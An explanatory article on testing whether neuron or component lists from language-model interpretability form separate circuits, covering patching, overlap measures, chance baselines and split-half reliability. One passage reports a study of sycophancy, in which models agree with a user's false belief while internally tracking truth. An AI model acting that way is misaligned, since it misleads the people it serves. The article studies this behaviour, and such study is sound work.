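# Testing Whether Neuron Sets or Layers Form Separate Circuits

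## What is being claimed when two sets of neurons are called separate circuits?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. A language model can make verbs agree with their subjects, recall capital cities and add numbers, and researchers may ask whether two such abilities use the same parts. A common approach is to list the neurons that matter most for each ability and compare the lists. If the lists share few neurons, or the neurons lie at different depths in the network, researchers usually conclude that the abilities have separate circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) reached such a conclusion about language and three kinds of reasoning in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, and supported it with further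 tests.

Short lists of neurons from a very large network can differ for reasons unrelated to separation, though the conclusion that they form separate circuits may well be right in a given case. People also use the word "separate" for claims that need quite different evidence.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and, after it, a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in terms that much later work on circuits uses. In their picture neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so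 the vector at any point is a running sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. With r(i) for the stream after layer i, a(i) for the attention output and m(i) for the MLP output,

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i).

Because the outputs add up, a late layer can use something an early layer contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

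An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Heads move information between tokens, which is how a plural subject can affect a verb several words later. The MLP block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer list of hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function to them, and then shrinks the result back to the size of the residual stream with a matrix multiplication called the down-projection. Here, a neuron means one of those hidden activations just before the down-projection.

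The size of a circuit depends on where in the MLP it is measured. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of the MLP's hidden activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of its outputs after the down-projection. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, some 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. They attribute the difference in size to the nonlinear function, which acts on each hidden activation individually and so favors distinct roles for single activations. Nothing comparable acts on the individual numbers in the output.

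Some studies work with components, meaning whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks, instead of neurons. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model family, has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so it has 1,056 components and 458,752 neurons. A claim that two tasks use separate circuits needs to name the unit, because the choice of unit can reverse the answer. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models at both levels. With their main scoring method, the component circuits of different tasks overlapped heavily even when the tasks were unrelated, while the neuron circuits hardly overlapped at all, except for two tasks from the same benchmark.

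### Finding the neurons that matter

Researchers test whether a neuron matters for a behaviour by ablating it, which means replacing its activation and observing how the output changes. The replacement value may be zero, the neuron's average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is risky. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that activations are seldom zero in normal operation, so a drop in performance may only mean that the intervention pushed the model into a state it never otherwise enters. Using the average is less risky but can cause the same problem.

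In activation patching, the replacement activation comes from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with its saved value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that activation is related to which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats the second run for each activation of interest.

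The choice of second prompt affects what such an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence would locate the activations that encode the prompt's language, but could miss the recall of the fact because both prompts involve the same fact. So "the neurons for this task" always means the neurons that respond to one particular contrast between prompts. Two lists of neurons may differ because the researcher used a different kind of contrast for each.

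Patching needs a separate run of the model for every neuron, which is expensive with 458,752 of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, need only two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model, one per prompt) and one backward pass, which computes gradients. The gradient for a neuron is the rate at which the output changes as its activation changes. Let z be a neuron's activation on the original prompt, z′ its activation on the altered prompt, and L the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Then

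importance score = (z − z′) × ∂L/∂z.

Suppose a neuron has activation 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the altered one, and L rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. The score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so swapping in the altered value should lower L by about 0.6. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the prompts and the output is sensitive to it. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with activation, which isn't true. When Syed and colleagues compared their scores for the connections in one small model with the results of real patching, the scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27).

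### The usual pipeline

Two invented tasks, in a model the size of Llama 3 8B, illustrate how these tools lead to a claim of separate circuits. In the agreement task, the model should prefer "are" after "The keys near the door" and "is" after the altered prompt "The key near the door". In the capitals task, the model should prefer "Lima" after "The capital of Peru is", and the altered prompt replaces Peru with Chile.

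The researcher writes several hundred pairs for each task, computes an importance score for every neuron on every pair, and averages each neuron's scores within each task. Each neuron then has one score for agreement and one for capitals. The researcher ranks all 458,752 neurons by agreement score and keeps the top 500, about 0.1 per cent of them, then does the same for capitals. These are the two top-k sets, with k = 500.

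The standard measure for comparing two sets of neurons is the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. If one set contains neurons 3, 8, 12, 20 and 31 and the other contains 8, 20, 44, 57 and 60, they share two of eight distinct neurons, so the overlap is 2/8 = 0.25. This is lower than the more intuitive figure of 0.4, the fraction of each set's neurons that are also in the other. For two sets of k neurons with s in common, the Jaccard overlap is s/(2k − s), so sets that share half their neurons score only 0.33.

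Suppose the agreement and capitals sets share 25 neurons, an overlap of 25/975, or 0.026. Suppose also that the median agreement neuron is in layer 14 and the median capitals neuron is in layer 22. The write-up concludes that grammar and factual recall run on separate circuits, with recall later in the network.

The 25 shared neurons and the two median layers are measurements. Calling the neuron sets circuits claims more than these measurements show, and calling them separate adds a further claim. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call something a circuit only if it is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that can do the task nearly as well as the whole model or at least recover much of its performance. Ranking neurons doesn't identify the connections between them, and nobody has yet checked whether the 500 neurons are enough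 to do any task.

### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest reading is that the lists differ. This describes the output of one procedure, with one scoring rule, one batch of prompts and one cutoff, and implies only that the Jaccard overlap is below 1. Almost any two rankings of half a million neurons will meet this standard, including two rankings for the same task. Li and Subramani made a separate neuron list for each of 1,000 examples of a task. For a typical model and task, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples covered only about 4 per cent of an example's list.

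A stronger reading is that each task needs its own neurons. This is a claim about the network, so testing it takes more than comparing the lists. Ablating the agreement neurons should damage agreement much more than capitals, and ablating the capitals neurons should do the reverse (a double dissociation). The damage should also exceed that from ablating equally many random neurons in the same layers. Much of each list should reappear when the researcher rebuilds it from new prompts. Li and Subramani treat recurrence across examples (consistency) and selective damage (specificity) as distinct properties, and their results support the distinction, since their neuron circuits were mostly specific but not consistent. The two lists can still overlap, because a network can have some neurons specific to each task and other general-purpose ones.

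The strongest claim is that the model computes the two tasks in different ways. For agreement, it might detect whether the subject is plural and carry this forward to the verb, while for capitals it might look up a stored association. If so, ablating everything outside the agreement circuit should leave the model able to choose the right verb but unable to name capitals. This is a transfer test, which runs one task's circuit on the other task's inputs.

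Two different sets of neurons can perform the same computation. For example, a model could hold two copies of the same look-up procedure, one for European capitals and one for South American capitals. Bayat Makou and colleagues found something close to this, which they call phantom specialization, at the level of components and their connections. They gave five small Pythia models a single copying task, varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words looked different. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also improved performance in the other ranges, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance.

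The inference also fails in the other direction, because the same neurons can take part in two different computations if they combine with different neurons or activate at different levels. The three readings run from weaker to stronger claims about the network, and the stronger claims need more evidence. However, the stronger readings don't strictly imply the weaker ones, and evidence for one reading doesn't automatically support the next.

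Measurements of overlap and transfer can disagree in practice. Hanna and colleagues found circuits in five language models for ten tasks, half of them about linguistic form (grammar, word endings) and half about using language to reason or recall facts. The circuits for form overlapped little with those for use, as one would expect if the two were separate. But the circuits for form also overlapped little with one another, so there was no sign of a single region for linguistic form. A transfer test showed a division that overlap alone had not, because circuits for form performed other form tasks better than they performed reasoning and recall tasks.

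### Two null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the default explanation that a statistical test is meant to rule out. Comparisons of neuron lists involve two null hypotheses, and much of the confusion comes from testing one and drawing conclusions about the other.

Under the chance null, the two sets are independent random draws from the candidate pool. Two such sets of 500 from 458,752 neurons would share about half a neuron on average. Agreement and capitals share 25, about fifty times as many. So the chance null is false in this example, and something causes certain neurons to score high on both tasks. The figure of 0.026 is therefore good evidence of sharing, even though it looked like near-total separation.

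The components that tasks share may be general-purpose. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components common to the circuits of all six of their tasks. Fourteen were whole MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which directed most of its attention to the marker that opens every text. Overlap that beats the chance null has some cause, but that cause may have little to do with either task.

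Under the same-circuit null hypothesis, the two tasks use the same neurons, and their lists differ only because of noise from the limited number of prompts, approximate scores, and near-ties at the cutoff. To claim that the circuits are separate, researchers need to reject this hypothesis, so they need to know how much two lists differ from noise alone. The direct way to measure this is to make the agreement list twice, from two disjoint halves of the agreement prompts.

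Suppose the agreement and capitals lists share 25 neurons. If the two agreement lists share 400 of their 500 neurons, 25 is far too few for noise to explain, and the tasks do draw on different neurons. If the two agreement lists share only 30, agreement overlaps with capitals about as much as it overlaps with itself, and the result gives no reason to believe the circuits are separate. The median layers need the same comparison, since a gap between layers 14 and 22 means little if two lists for one task can be equally far apart. Even clearly rejecting the same-circuit null shows only that the scores reliably pick out different neurons. Testing whether the tasks need those neurons requires ablation, and testing whether the computations differ requires transfer tests.

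If the lists share one neuron or none, and the overlap is no greater than expected by chance, this does not prove that the circuits are separate. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, explains that a conventional p-value can count against a null hypothesis but never in its favour. A test that fails to rule out chance therefore hasn't shown that the overlap is due to chance.

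Even if two neuron lists overlap only as much as chance predicts, that does not show that the tasks use separate circuits. If the scores were so noisy that the ranking was effectively random, two lists for the same task would share about half a neuron on average, exactly as the chance null predicts. Treating chance-level overlap as evidence of separation would then imply that the task has a separate circuit from itself. Short lists can also miss shared neurons even when the scores are good. If one in twenty of the important neurons served both tasks, two lists of 20 would still have no neuron in common more than a third of the time.

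## How much overlap would chance alone produce?

In a large network, chance produces very little overlap. Two random lists of 100 neurons from a pool of half a million will almost never share a neuron, so finding no overlap between two real lists of that length is not evidence that the tasks use separate circuits. Longer lists, smaller pools and uneven selection increase the overlap expected by chance, sometimes more than tenfold.

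### Two random lists

Suppose the candidate pool has N neurons and each list has k. Keep the first list fixed and draw the second at random. Each neuron in the second list has a probability of k/N of being in the first as well, and there are k of them, so the average number of shared neurons is

k × (k/N) = k²/N.

The probability of sharing exactly s neurons follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

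P(s) = C(k, s) × C(N − k, k − s) / C(N, k).

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The numerator counts the lists with s neurons from the first list and k − s from outside it. The denominator counts all possible lists.

Putting the average of k²/N into the formula for Jaccard overlap, s/(2k − s), gives a typical value of

k/(2N − k).

This formula is slightly off, because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages, but the error is negligible when the lists are a small part of the pool. For example, *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), a study of DNA sequence models, gives a chance overlap of 0.020 for two lists of 20 drawn from 512 positions. The formula gives 20/1,004, or 0.0199.

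For the lists to share nothing, each neuron in the second list has to miss the first. One neuron misses with probability 1 − k/N, and k neurons in a row miss with a probability of about

(1 − k/N)^k ≈ exp(−k²/N).

Everything therefore depends on k²/N. Doubling the length of both lists quadruples the average number of shared neurons.

Many papers report only the Jaccard overlap J. Solving for s gives s = 2kJ/(1 + J), and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses this conversion to test lists of ten attention heads against chance.

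For the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3 8B, the formulas give these values:

| Neurons in each list | Average number shared | Chance of sharing none | Typical Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.0001 |
| 500 | 0.54 | 58% | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 11% | 0.0011 |
| 1,170 | 3.0 | 5% | 0.0013 |
| 4,588 (1% of the pool) | 46 | practically nil | 0.0050 |

By convention, a result counts against a null hypothesis if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. Zero overlap meets that standard only when each list has at least about 1,170 neurons. With shorter lists, even zero overlap cannot show that two tasks share fewer neurons than chance predicts.

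Researchers have nonetheless treated zero overlap between short lists as evidence. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, patched neurons one at a time and listed the 30 with the largest effect on subject-verb agreement in each of several sentence structures. They made similar lists for two comparison tasks, which involved common word pairs and plausible combinations of nouns and adjectives. The agreement lists shared no neurons, or almost none, with the comparison lists, and the researchers concluded that the agreement neurons were specific to agreement. But the two models had 9,984 and 25,600 neurons, so two random lists of 30 would share an average of 0.09 neurons in the smaller model and 0.035 in the larger. In either model, at least 91 per cent of pairs of random lists would share no neurons.

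The overlap between lists for different agreement structures is more informative. Random lists would not overlap that much, so the method can find sharing where it exists. This gives some weight to the zero overlaps between the agreement lists and the comparison list, but a comparison list that was mostly noise would have produced zeros too.

With long lists, overlap can fall clearly below chance, which also needs explaining. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compared the top 2 per cent of neurons for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code in Mistral 7B, which also has 458,752 neurons. Two random lists of that length would share about 183 neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.010. Spanish and Chinese had the highest overlap, at 0.0029, or about 53 neurons, and every other pair was at 0.0001 or below.

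Chance can't explain so little overlap, but the scoring rule may. Each neuron's score was its activation for one domain as a share of its activation across all four, so a neuron with a high share for Chinese must have a low share for Spanish. Lists for four academic subjects, scored the same way, also overlapped less than chance predicts for five of the six pairs. But when Armstrong and colleagues ablated the lists, they found selective damage only for the languages and concluded that the subjects had no dedicated neurons. So lists can overlap less than chance predicts even when ablation doesn't support a separation.

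### Small pools and filtered pools

The candidate pool contains only the neurons that could have entered a list, and it is often much smaller than the network. If a study ranks only the 14,336 neurons in one layer, two random lists of 100 share 0.70 neurons on average and share none about half the time. With a pool of that size, each list needs about 206 neurons before zero overlap is evidence against chance.

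The pool is very small when the units are attention heads or whole layers. Two random sets of 5 from a pool of 20 share 1.25 members on average. The exact probability of no overlap is C(15, 5)/C(20, 5) = 3,003/15,504, or 19 per cent. The exponential formula gives 29 per cent because it assumes that k is small compared with N. The sets share three or more members 7 per cent of the time. At the 5 per cent level, then, only an overlap of four or five would be significantly more than chance, and even an overlap of zero would not be significantly less.

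Chance overlap is also high when the lists take up much of the pool. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, extracted circuits made of individual parameters from GPT-2. They measured overlap as the fraction of one circuit that was also in the other. For random circuits, this equals the fraction of the model that each circuit occupies. Circuits with 5 per cent of the parameters overlapped by 13 to 18 per cent, about three times the chance level. Circuits with half the parameters overlapped by 58 to 61 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent that chance would produce.

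A single study may need several baselines. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), random sets of 100 connections had Jaccard overlaps between 0.5 and 6.8 per cent, depending on the condition. By the formula above, these overlaps correspond to pools of roughly 10,000 and 800 connections. Comparing raw overlaps across such conditions can be misleading. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* describes a similar problem in biology, where the task was to find the stretch of DNA that a given protein binds. The chance score varied 3.6-fold between proteins because some bind longer stretches than others. After correction for chance, one protein that had counted as a failure had the second-highest score.

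Filtering the neurons before ranking them shrinks the pool, which raises the overlap expected by chance. Suppose a researcher discards neurons that seldom activate and keeps a tenth of the network. Two random lists of 500 would then share 5.4 neurons on average instead of 0.54. The overlap of 25 neurons between the agreement and capitals lists would drop from 46 times the chance level to less than 5 times, even if filtering left both lists unchanged.

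The calculation changes if each task has its own filter. Han and colleagues kept only neurons with positive attribution scores for a task, those whose activations supported the right answer, and then took the top 0.1 per cent. If two filters leave pools of M₁ and M₂ neurons with M₁₂ in common, random lists of k neurons from each pool share k² × M₁₂/(M₁ × M₂) neurons on average. This is twice the unfiltered value if both filters keep the same half of the network, but equal to it if they keep independent random halves, because the pools then have only a quarter of the network in common.

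The lists in that study had between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. If each list is 0.1 per cent of one common pool, two random lists would share 1.3 to 2.5 neurons on average, and between 8 and 27 per cent of random pairs would share none. So even in that study, an overlap of zero between two tasks would not be significantly below chance.

Filters can also remove the neurons that tasks are most likely to share. Before ranking, Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1 per cent of neurons that were most active across all domains, because removing those damages everything. This exclusion is sensible for an ablation experiment and barely changes the chance baseline, but it could lower the observed overlap.

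### Baselines that allow for uneven selection

In real rankings, some neurons are more likely to place high than others. These may be neurons in certain layers, certain kinds of unit, or neurons that are active on almost any text. Each of these biases makes two lists overlap even if the tasks have nothing else in common, so a good baseline accounts for them.

A layer-matched baseline keeps the number of neurons that each list takes from each layer and randomises only which neurons they are. If layer l has n_l neurons, of which a_l are in the first list and b_l in the second, the average number shared is

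Σ a_l × b_l / n_l,

summed over the layers. For two lists of 500 spread evenly over 32 layers, this comes to 0.54 again. If both lists are confined to the same four layers, with 125 neurons in each, it rises to 4.4. If they have no layers in common it is zero, and the comparison is then empty, since no neuron could have been in both.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used this baseline for attention heads. Pandey ranked heads twice, by their importance for sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief) and by their importance for telling true statements from false ones. The top heads were largely the same, with 13 of 15 shared in a small Gemma model. To check whether they overlapped only because both rankings favoured the same layers, Pandey shuffled the heads within each layer 10,000 times. In all eight models, the p-value was below 1 in 10,000, which is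 as low as that many shuffles can show.

Type-matching applies the same formula to kinds of unit instead of layers, and it can make an enormous difference for components. Imagine two circuits of 50 components in Llama 3 8B, each with 28 of the 32 MLP blocks and 22 of the 1,024 attention heads. If all 1,056 components were equally likely to be chosen, the circuits would share 2.4 on average, a Jaccard overlap of 0.02. Matching by type gives

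28²/32 + 22²/1,024 = 24.5 + 0.5 = 25,

and a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. The circuits would look substantially shared simply because both include most of the MLP blocks.

This may explain part of the contrast Li and Subramani found between component and neuron circuits. In the Gemma-2 models, with their main scoring method, component circuits for any two tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00, while neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19 for all but one pair. Most of the shared components in Llama 3.2 3B were MLP blocks, so a type-matched baseline for the component circuits could be far above the uniform one.

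Type-matching doesn't always matter. The smaller circuits that Ge and colleagues extracted included 37 per cent of the parameters in LayerNorm (layers that rescale the residual stream) but only 4 or 5 per cent of those in attention and MLP blocks. Despite this large difference, LayerNorm contributes almost nothing to the expected overlap because it has fewer than one in a thousand of GPT-2's parameters.

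Tasks may also share some kinds of unit more than others. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1 per cent of units separately in attention and MLP blocks, for mathematics, code and general text. The Jaccard overlap across all three domains was 0.264 for attention units and 0.085 for MLP neurons. Because both kinds had the same cutoff, selecting units uniformly at random would give the same near-zero expected overlap for each. A list that mixes the two kinds will tend to show more overlap if it has more attention units.

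A score-weighted baseline gives each neuron its own probability of selection. If neuron i enters the first list with probability p_i and the second, independently, with probability q_i, the average number of shared neurons is Σ p_i × q_i. This equals k²/N when every probability is k/N, and is larger when the probabilities favour the same neurons in both lists.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the network's neurons are general-purpose and fill half of every list of 500. Two lists would then share 250²/4,588 + 250²/454,164 = 13.8 neurons on average by chance, about 25 times the uniform baseline. The 25 neurons shared by agreement and capitals still exceed this weighted baseline, but the p-value rises from below 10⁻³² to a few tenths of a per cent. An overlap of only three neurons would be significantly above the uniform baseline and significantly below the weighted one.

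The selection probabilities should come from tasks other than the two under comparison. If a researcher estimates them from the agreement and capitals scores, any neurons that those two tasks share will get high probabilities for both, and the baseline will include the sharing that the test is meant to detect.

### Comparing with unrelated tasks and untrained networks

Researchers can avoid modelling these preferences by measuring how much unrelated tasks overlap. Pandey did this with sentiment and topic tasks, whose top heads overlapped at 4 to 7 times the uniform chance level. Pairs of tasks that both involved judging correctness overlapped at 12 to 25 times that level. A researcher using only the hypergeometric formula would report a shared circuit at 5 times chance, even though almost any two tasks in that model might overlap that much.

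Another approach is to shuffle the labels. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) first uses the exact hypergeometric test to check the overlap between the speech neurons and the text neurons for one label, such as an emotion. It then tests whether matching labels overlap more than mismatched ones, by reassigning the text labels in every possible order. With five emotions there are 120 orders, so the p-value can't go below 1/120. With two genders it can't go below 1/2, which is too high for the test to be useful.

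Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels of their tasks 10,000 times to test whether tasks from the same domain overlapped more than tasks from different domains. If some neurons tend to be selected whatever the task, both kinds of overlap increase, so this tendency is less of a problem here than in a comparison with random draws. But because the test compares groups of tasks, it can't establish that any particular pair has separate circuits.

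Another comparison uses an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. Any pattern in its overlaps must come from the inputs, the architecture or the scoring rule, because the network has learned nothing. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, made this comparison for an image classifier and for Mistral 7B. They scored each neuron by its activity on one category of images or text relative to a general reference set, and selected the highest-scoring neurons for each category. They then measured what fraction of each category's neurons were also selected for each of the other categories.

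The pattern of overlaps was quite similar in the trained and untrained versions of both models, though training changed the amounts. In the image classifier, two categories of vehicles that had shared few neurons came to share many more, and in Mistral the overlaps fell overall. Pochinkov and colleagues took the similarity as evidence that some structure exists before training and that training refines it. The similarity also means that a sensible-looking map of which categories share neurons isn't enough to show learned specialisation. The researchers used only one set of random weights for each model, so their results don't show how much such maps vary between untrained networks.

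Mueller and colleagues had earlier tested an untrained version of multilingual BERT and found almost no overlap between its lists. The results probably differ because the two studies used different scoring rules. Pochinkov and colleagues scored activation, and similar texts can activate similar neurons even when the weights are random. Mueller and colleagues scored each neuron's effect on the choice between verb forms, and an untrained model has learned nothing about verbs. An untrained baseline is therefore only useful if it uses the same scoring rule as the main analysis.

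### Why a tiny p-value can go with mostly different lists

A p-value for overlap measures how unlikely the observed overlap, or a larger one, would be by chance, not how much the lists have in common. Random lists from a large pool share so few neurons that a small overlap is enough to reject chance. Two random lists of 500 from 458,752 neurons share three or more less than 2 per cent of the time. An overlap of three is therefore significant by the usual standard, even though 497 of the 500 neurons in each list are missing from the other.

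Published results include cases nearly as extreme. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that predict when Gemma 3 4B will give a false answer. Their method selected 4 to 10 neurons from a pool of 348,160 for each of three sets of questions. Two of the resulting lists shared one neuron out of 13 distinct neurons, which they classed as significant overlap (p = 0.0001). Another pair shared none, as would more than 99.9 per cent of random pairs of lists that size.

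When a prompt contains a false claim, a model has to choose between that claim and what it learned earlier. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied whether instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, replaces the circuit that makes this choice or only adjusts it. For three model families, they used the exact hypergeometric test to compare the original model's most important heads and connections with those of its tuned version.

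Two random lists of ten heads would rarely share more than one, but the real lists shared seven to nine (p ≤ 7 × 10⁻¹⁵). The result for connections was less clear. In the Qwen model, 28 of the top 50 connections were the same before and after tuning. That is far more than chance would produce (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹³), but the Jaccard overlap was only 0.39, because 44 of the 72 distinct connections were in just one list.

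Pandere and colleagues had decided in advance to count a Jaccard overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low. Qwen's result fell between the two, so they called it ambiguous. The p-value could not have distinguished high overlap from low. Their pools had at least 87,000 connections, so just two shared connections between two lists of 50 would be enough to reject chance at p < 0.001, even though the Jaccard overlap would be only 0.02. Qwen's overlap also depended on the cutoff. It was 0.67 for the top 10 connections and 0.35 for the top 1,000.

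Reporting overlap as a multiple of chance can be just as misleading. Pandey set the length of each list to about √N, so that chance would produce roughly one shared head in every model. The highest possible multiple is therefore about √N, which grows with the size of the model. The lists shared 13 of 15 heads in the small Gemma model, or 12 times chance, and 57 of 72 in Llama 3.1 70B, or 56 times chance. Llama's multiple was more than four times as large, but its fraction of shared heads was lower, at 79 per cent compared with 87. Pandey reports the fraction alongside the multiple for this reason.

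## How much does one task's neuron list overlap with itself?

To test the null hypothesis that two tasks use the same circuit, we need to measure how much two neuron lists for the same task differ through noise alone. These lists can differ almost as much as lists for different tasks.

### Why a cutoff magnifies noise

An importance score is an average over a limited number of prompts, so other prompts would give a slightly different score. This doesn't matter for most neurons, because they score far below the top 500. But many neurons may score close to the 500th, and a small change can move any of them in or out of the list. Suppose two neurons' true scores differ by 5 per cent and each measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The weaker neuron will outrank the stronger one more than a third of the time.

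Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, modelled this by adding normally distributed noise to each item's true score. They compared the noisy ranking with the true one in two ways: by the fraction of pairs in the same order, and by the fraction of the true top K that stayed in the top K. Noise did much more damage to the top-K list. If the true scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation σ_t, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the expected fraction of pairs in the right order is

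1/2 + arctan(σ_t/σ)/180°.

This comes to 75 per cent when the noise is as large as the spread of true scores.

In the same model, if the noise is as large as the true spread in effects, two rankings of 458,752 neurons for one task would put two-thirds of all pairs in the same order, but their top 500 would share only about 28 neurons. The lists for two different tasks, agreement and capitals, share 25. Using four times as many prompts would halve the noise and raise the overlap to about 130 neurons, still only a quarter of each list. Real lists should overlap more if a few neurons have far larger effects than the rest, since those neurons will stay in the top 500 whichever prompts are used.

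### The precedent from cancer research

Cancer researchers met this problem two decades ago. Several groups had published lists of genes whose activity predicted survival in breast cancer, but the lists overlapped very little. One had 456 genes and another had 231, and only 17 genes were in both. The obvious possible explanations were differences in patients, laboratory technology and methods of analysis.

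Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed all of these differences by using one dataset of 96 patients and one method. They ranked 5,852 genes by their correlation with survival and kept the top 70, then repeated this for many different selections of 77 patients. Any two selections had at least 58 patients in common, but their lists shared only 33.7 of 70 genes on average. When they drew the 77 patients with replacement, which leaves fewer patients in common, the lists shared 12.2 genes. Random lists would share 0.84, so the rankings contained real information, even though the lists were mostly different.

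The instability had three causes. Many genes were correlated with survival (1,234, allowing for about 10 per cent false discoveries), the correlations were similar in size, and each one varied by about 0.1 from sample to sample. Even the top genes had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5. Neuron rankings can easily have the same three properties. Li and Subramani found little reuse of neurons from prompt to prompt, which suggests that the rankings often do have them.

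More data increases the overlap between lists, but slowly. *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany, 2006) estimated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* (Kim, 2009) pooled 1,372 samples and found an average overlap of 17 per cent between lists based on 600 samples each. Different lists can still give similar predictions. With only 300 samples, predictions from different lists agreed about 95 per cent of the time.

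### The same-circuit null in formulas

Imagine that a task depends on exactly 100 neurons, and that each has a probability of 0.3 of entering any given list of 100. A typical list contains 30 of these neurons and 70 irrelevant ones. Two lists from separate prompts share

100 × 0.3² = 9

of the true neurons on average. The irrelevant neurons add almost nothing if they come at random from half a million. The Jaccard overlap is therefore 9/191, or about 0.05. If a second task used exactly the same 100 neurons, with the same probabilities, its lists would also have an overlap of 0.05 with the first task's lists. A researcher who saw only that figure would probably report separate circuits.

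In general, let π_i be the probability that neuron i enters a list for task A, given a certain number of prompts, and ρ_i the corresponding probability for task B. Lists made from separate prompts share, on average,

- Σπ_i² neurons if both are for task A
- Σρ_i² neurons if both are for task B
- Σπ_iρ_i neurons if one is for each task.

Under the strict same-circuit null, π_i = ρ_i for every neuron, so the three sums are equal. The natural measure is the overlap between tasks relative to the overlap within them:

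R = Σπ_iρ_i / √(Σπ_i² × Σρ_i²).

R is 0 if no neuron can enter both tasks' lists, and 1 if the two sets of probabilities are the same or proportional to each other. It has the same form as the correction psychologists apply when they correlate two unreliable tests. The table shows how much it can vary when agreement and capitals share 25 of 500 neurons:

| Shared by two agreement lists | Shared by two capitals lists | Shared between tasks | R |
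|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 25 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 400 | 25 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 30 | 25 | 0.83 |

The middle row shows why both tasks need a second list. The capitals lists are reliable, so if both tasks used the same 500 neurons and the agreement scores were just noisier, the two tasks' lists should share about 110 neurons. They share far fewer. Without the second capitals list, the result would look like a shared circuit with noisy scores, because agreement overlaps with capitals almost as much as with itself.

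An R slightly below 1 doesn't refute the same-circuit null. If neurons enter the list independently, the number of shared neurons has a standard deviation of at most the square root of its average, so an expected 30 could easily come out as 25. The variation is larger if neurons' scores rise and fall together. Noise can also lower R by affecting one task's weak neurons more than its strong ones, because the two sets of probabilities are then no longer proportional.

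When the pool is small, R needs a correction for chance overlap. Subtracting k²/N from each of the three sums turns R into the ordinary correlation between the two tasks' inclusion probabilities. For components, it is better to subtract the type-matched baseline. For example, two circuits of 50 components might share 25 by chance because both include most of the MLP blocks. If circuits for the same task share 40 and circuits for different tasks share 30, R is 30/40 = 0.75 before correction and 5/15 = 0.33 after.

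### Splitting the prompts in half

Split-half overlap estimates these sums directly:

1. Shuffle each task's prompts and divide them into two halves with no prompt in common. Keep near-duplicates in the same half.
2. Score and rank the neurons separately in each half, which gives two lists for agreement and two for capitals.
3. Count the neurons shared by the two agreement lists and by the two capitals lists. Then count the neurons shared by each agreement list and each capitals list, and average these four counts.
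4. Calculate R, repeat with other random splits, and average the results.

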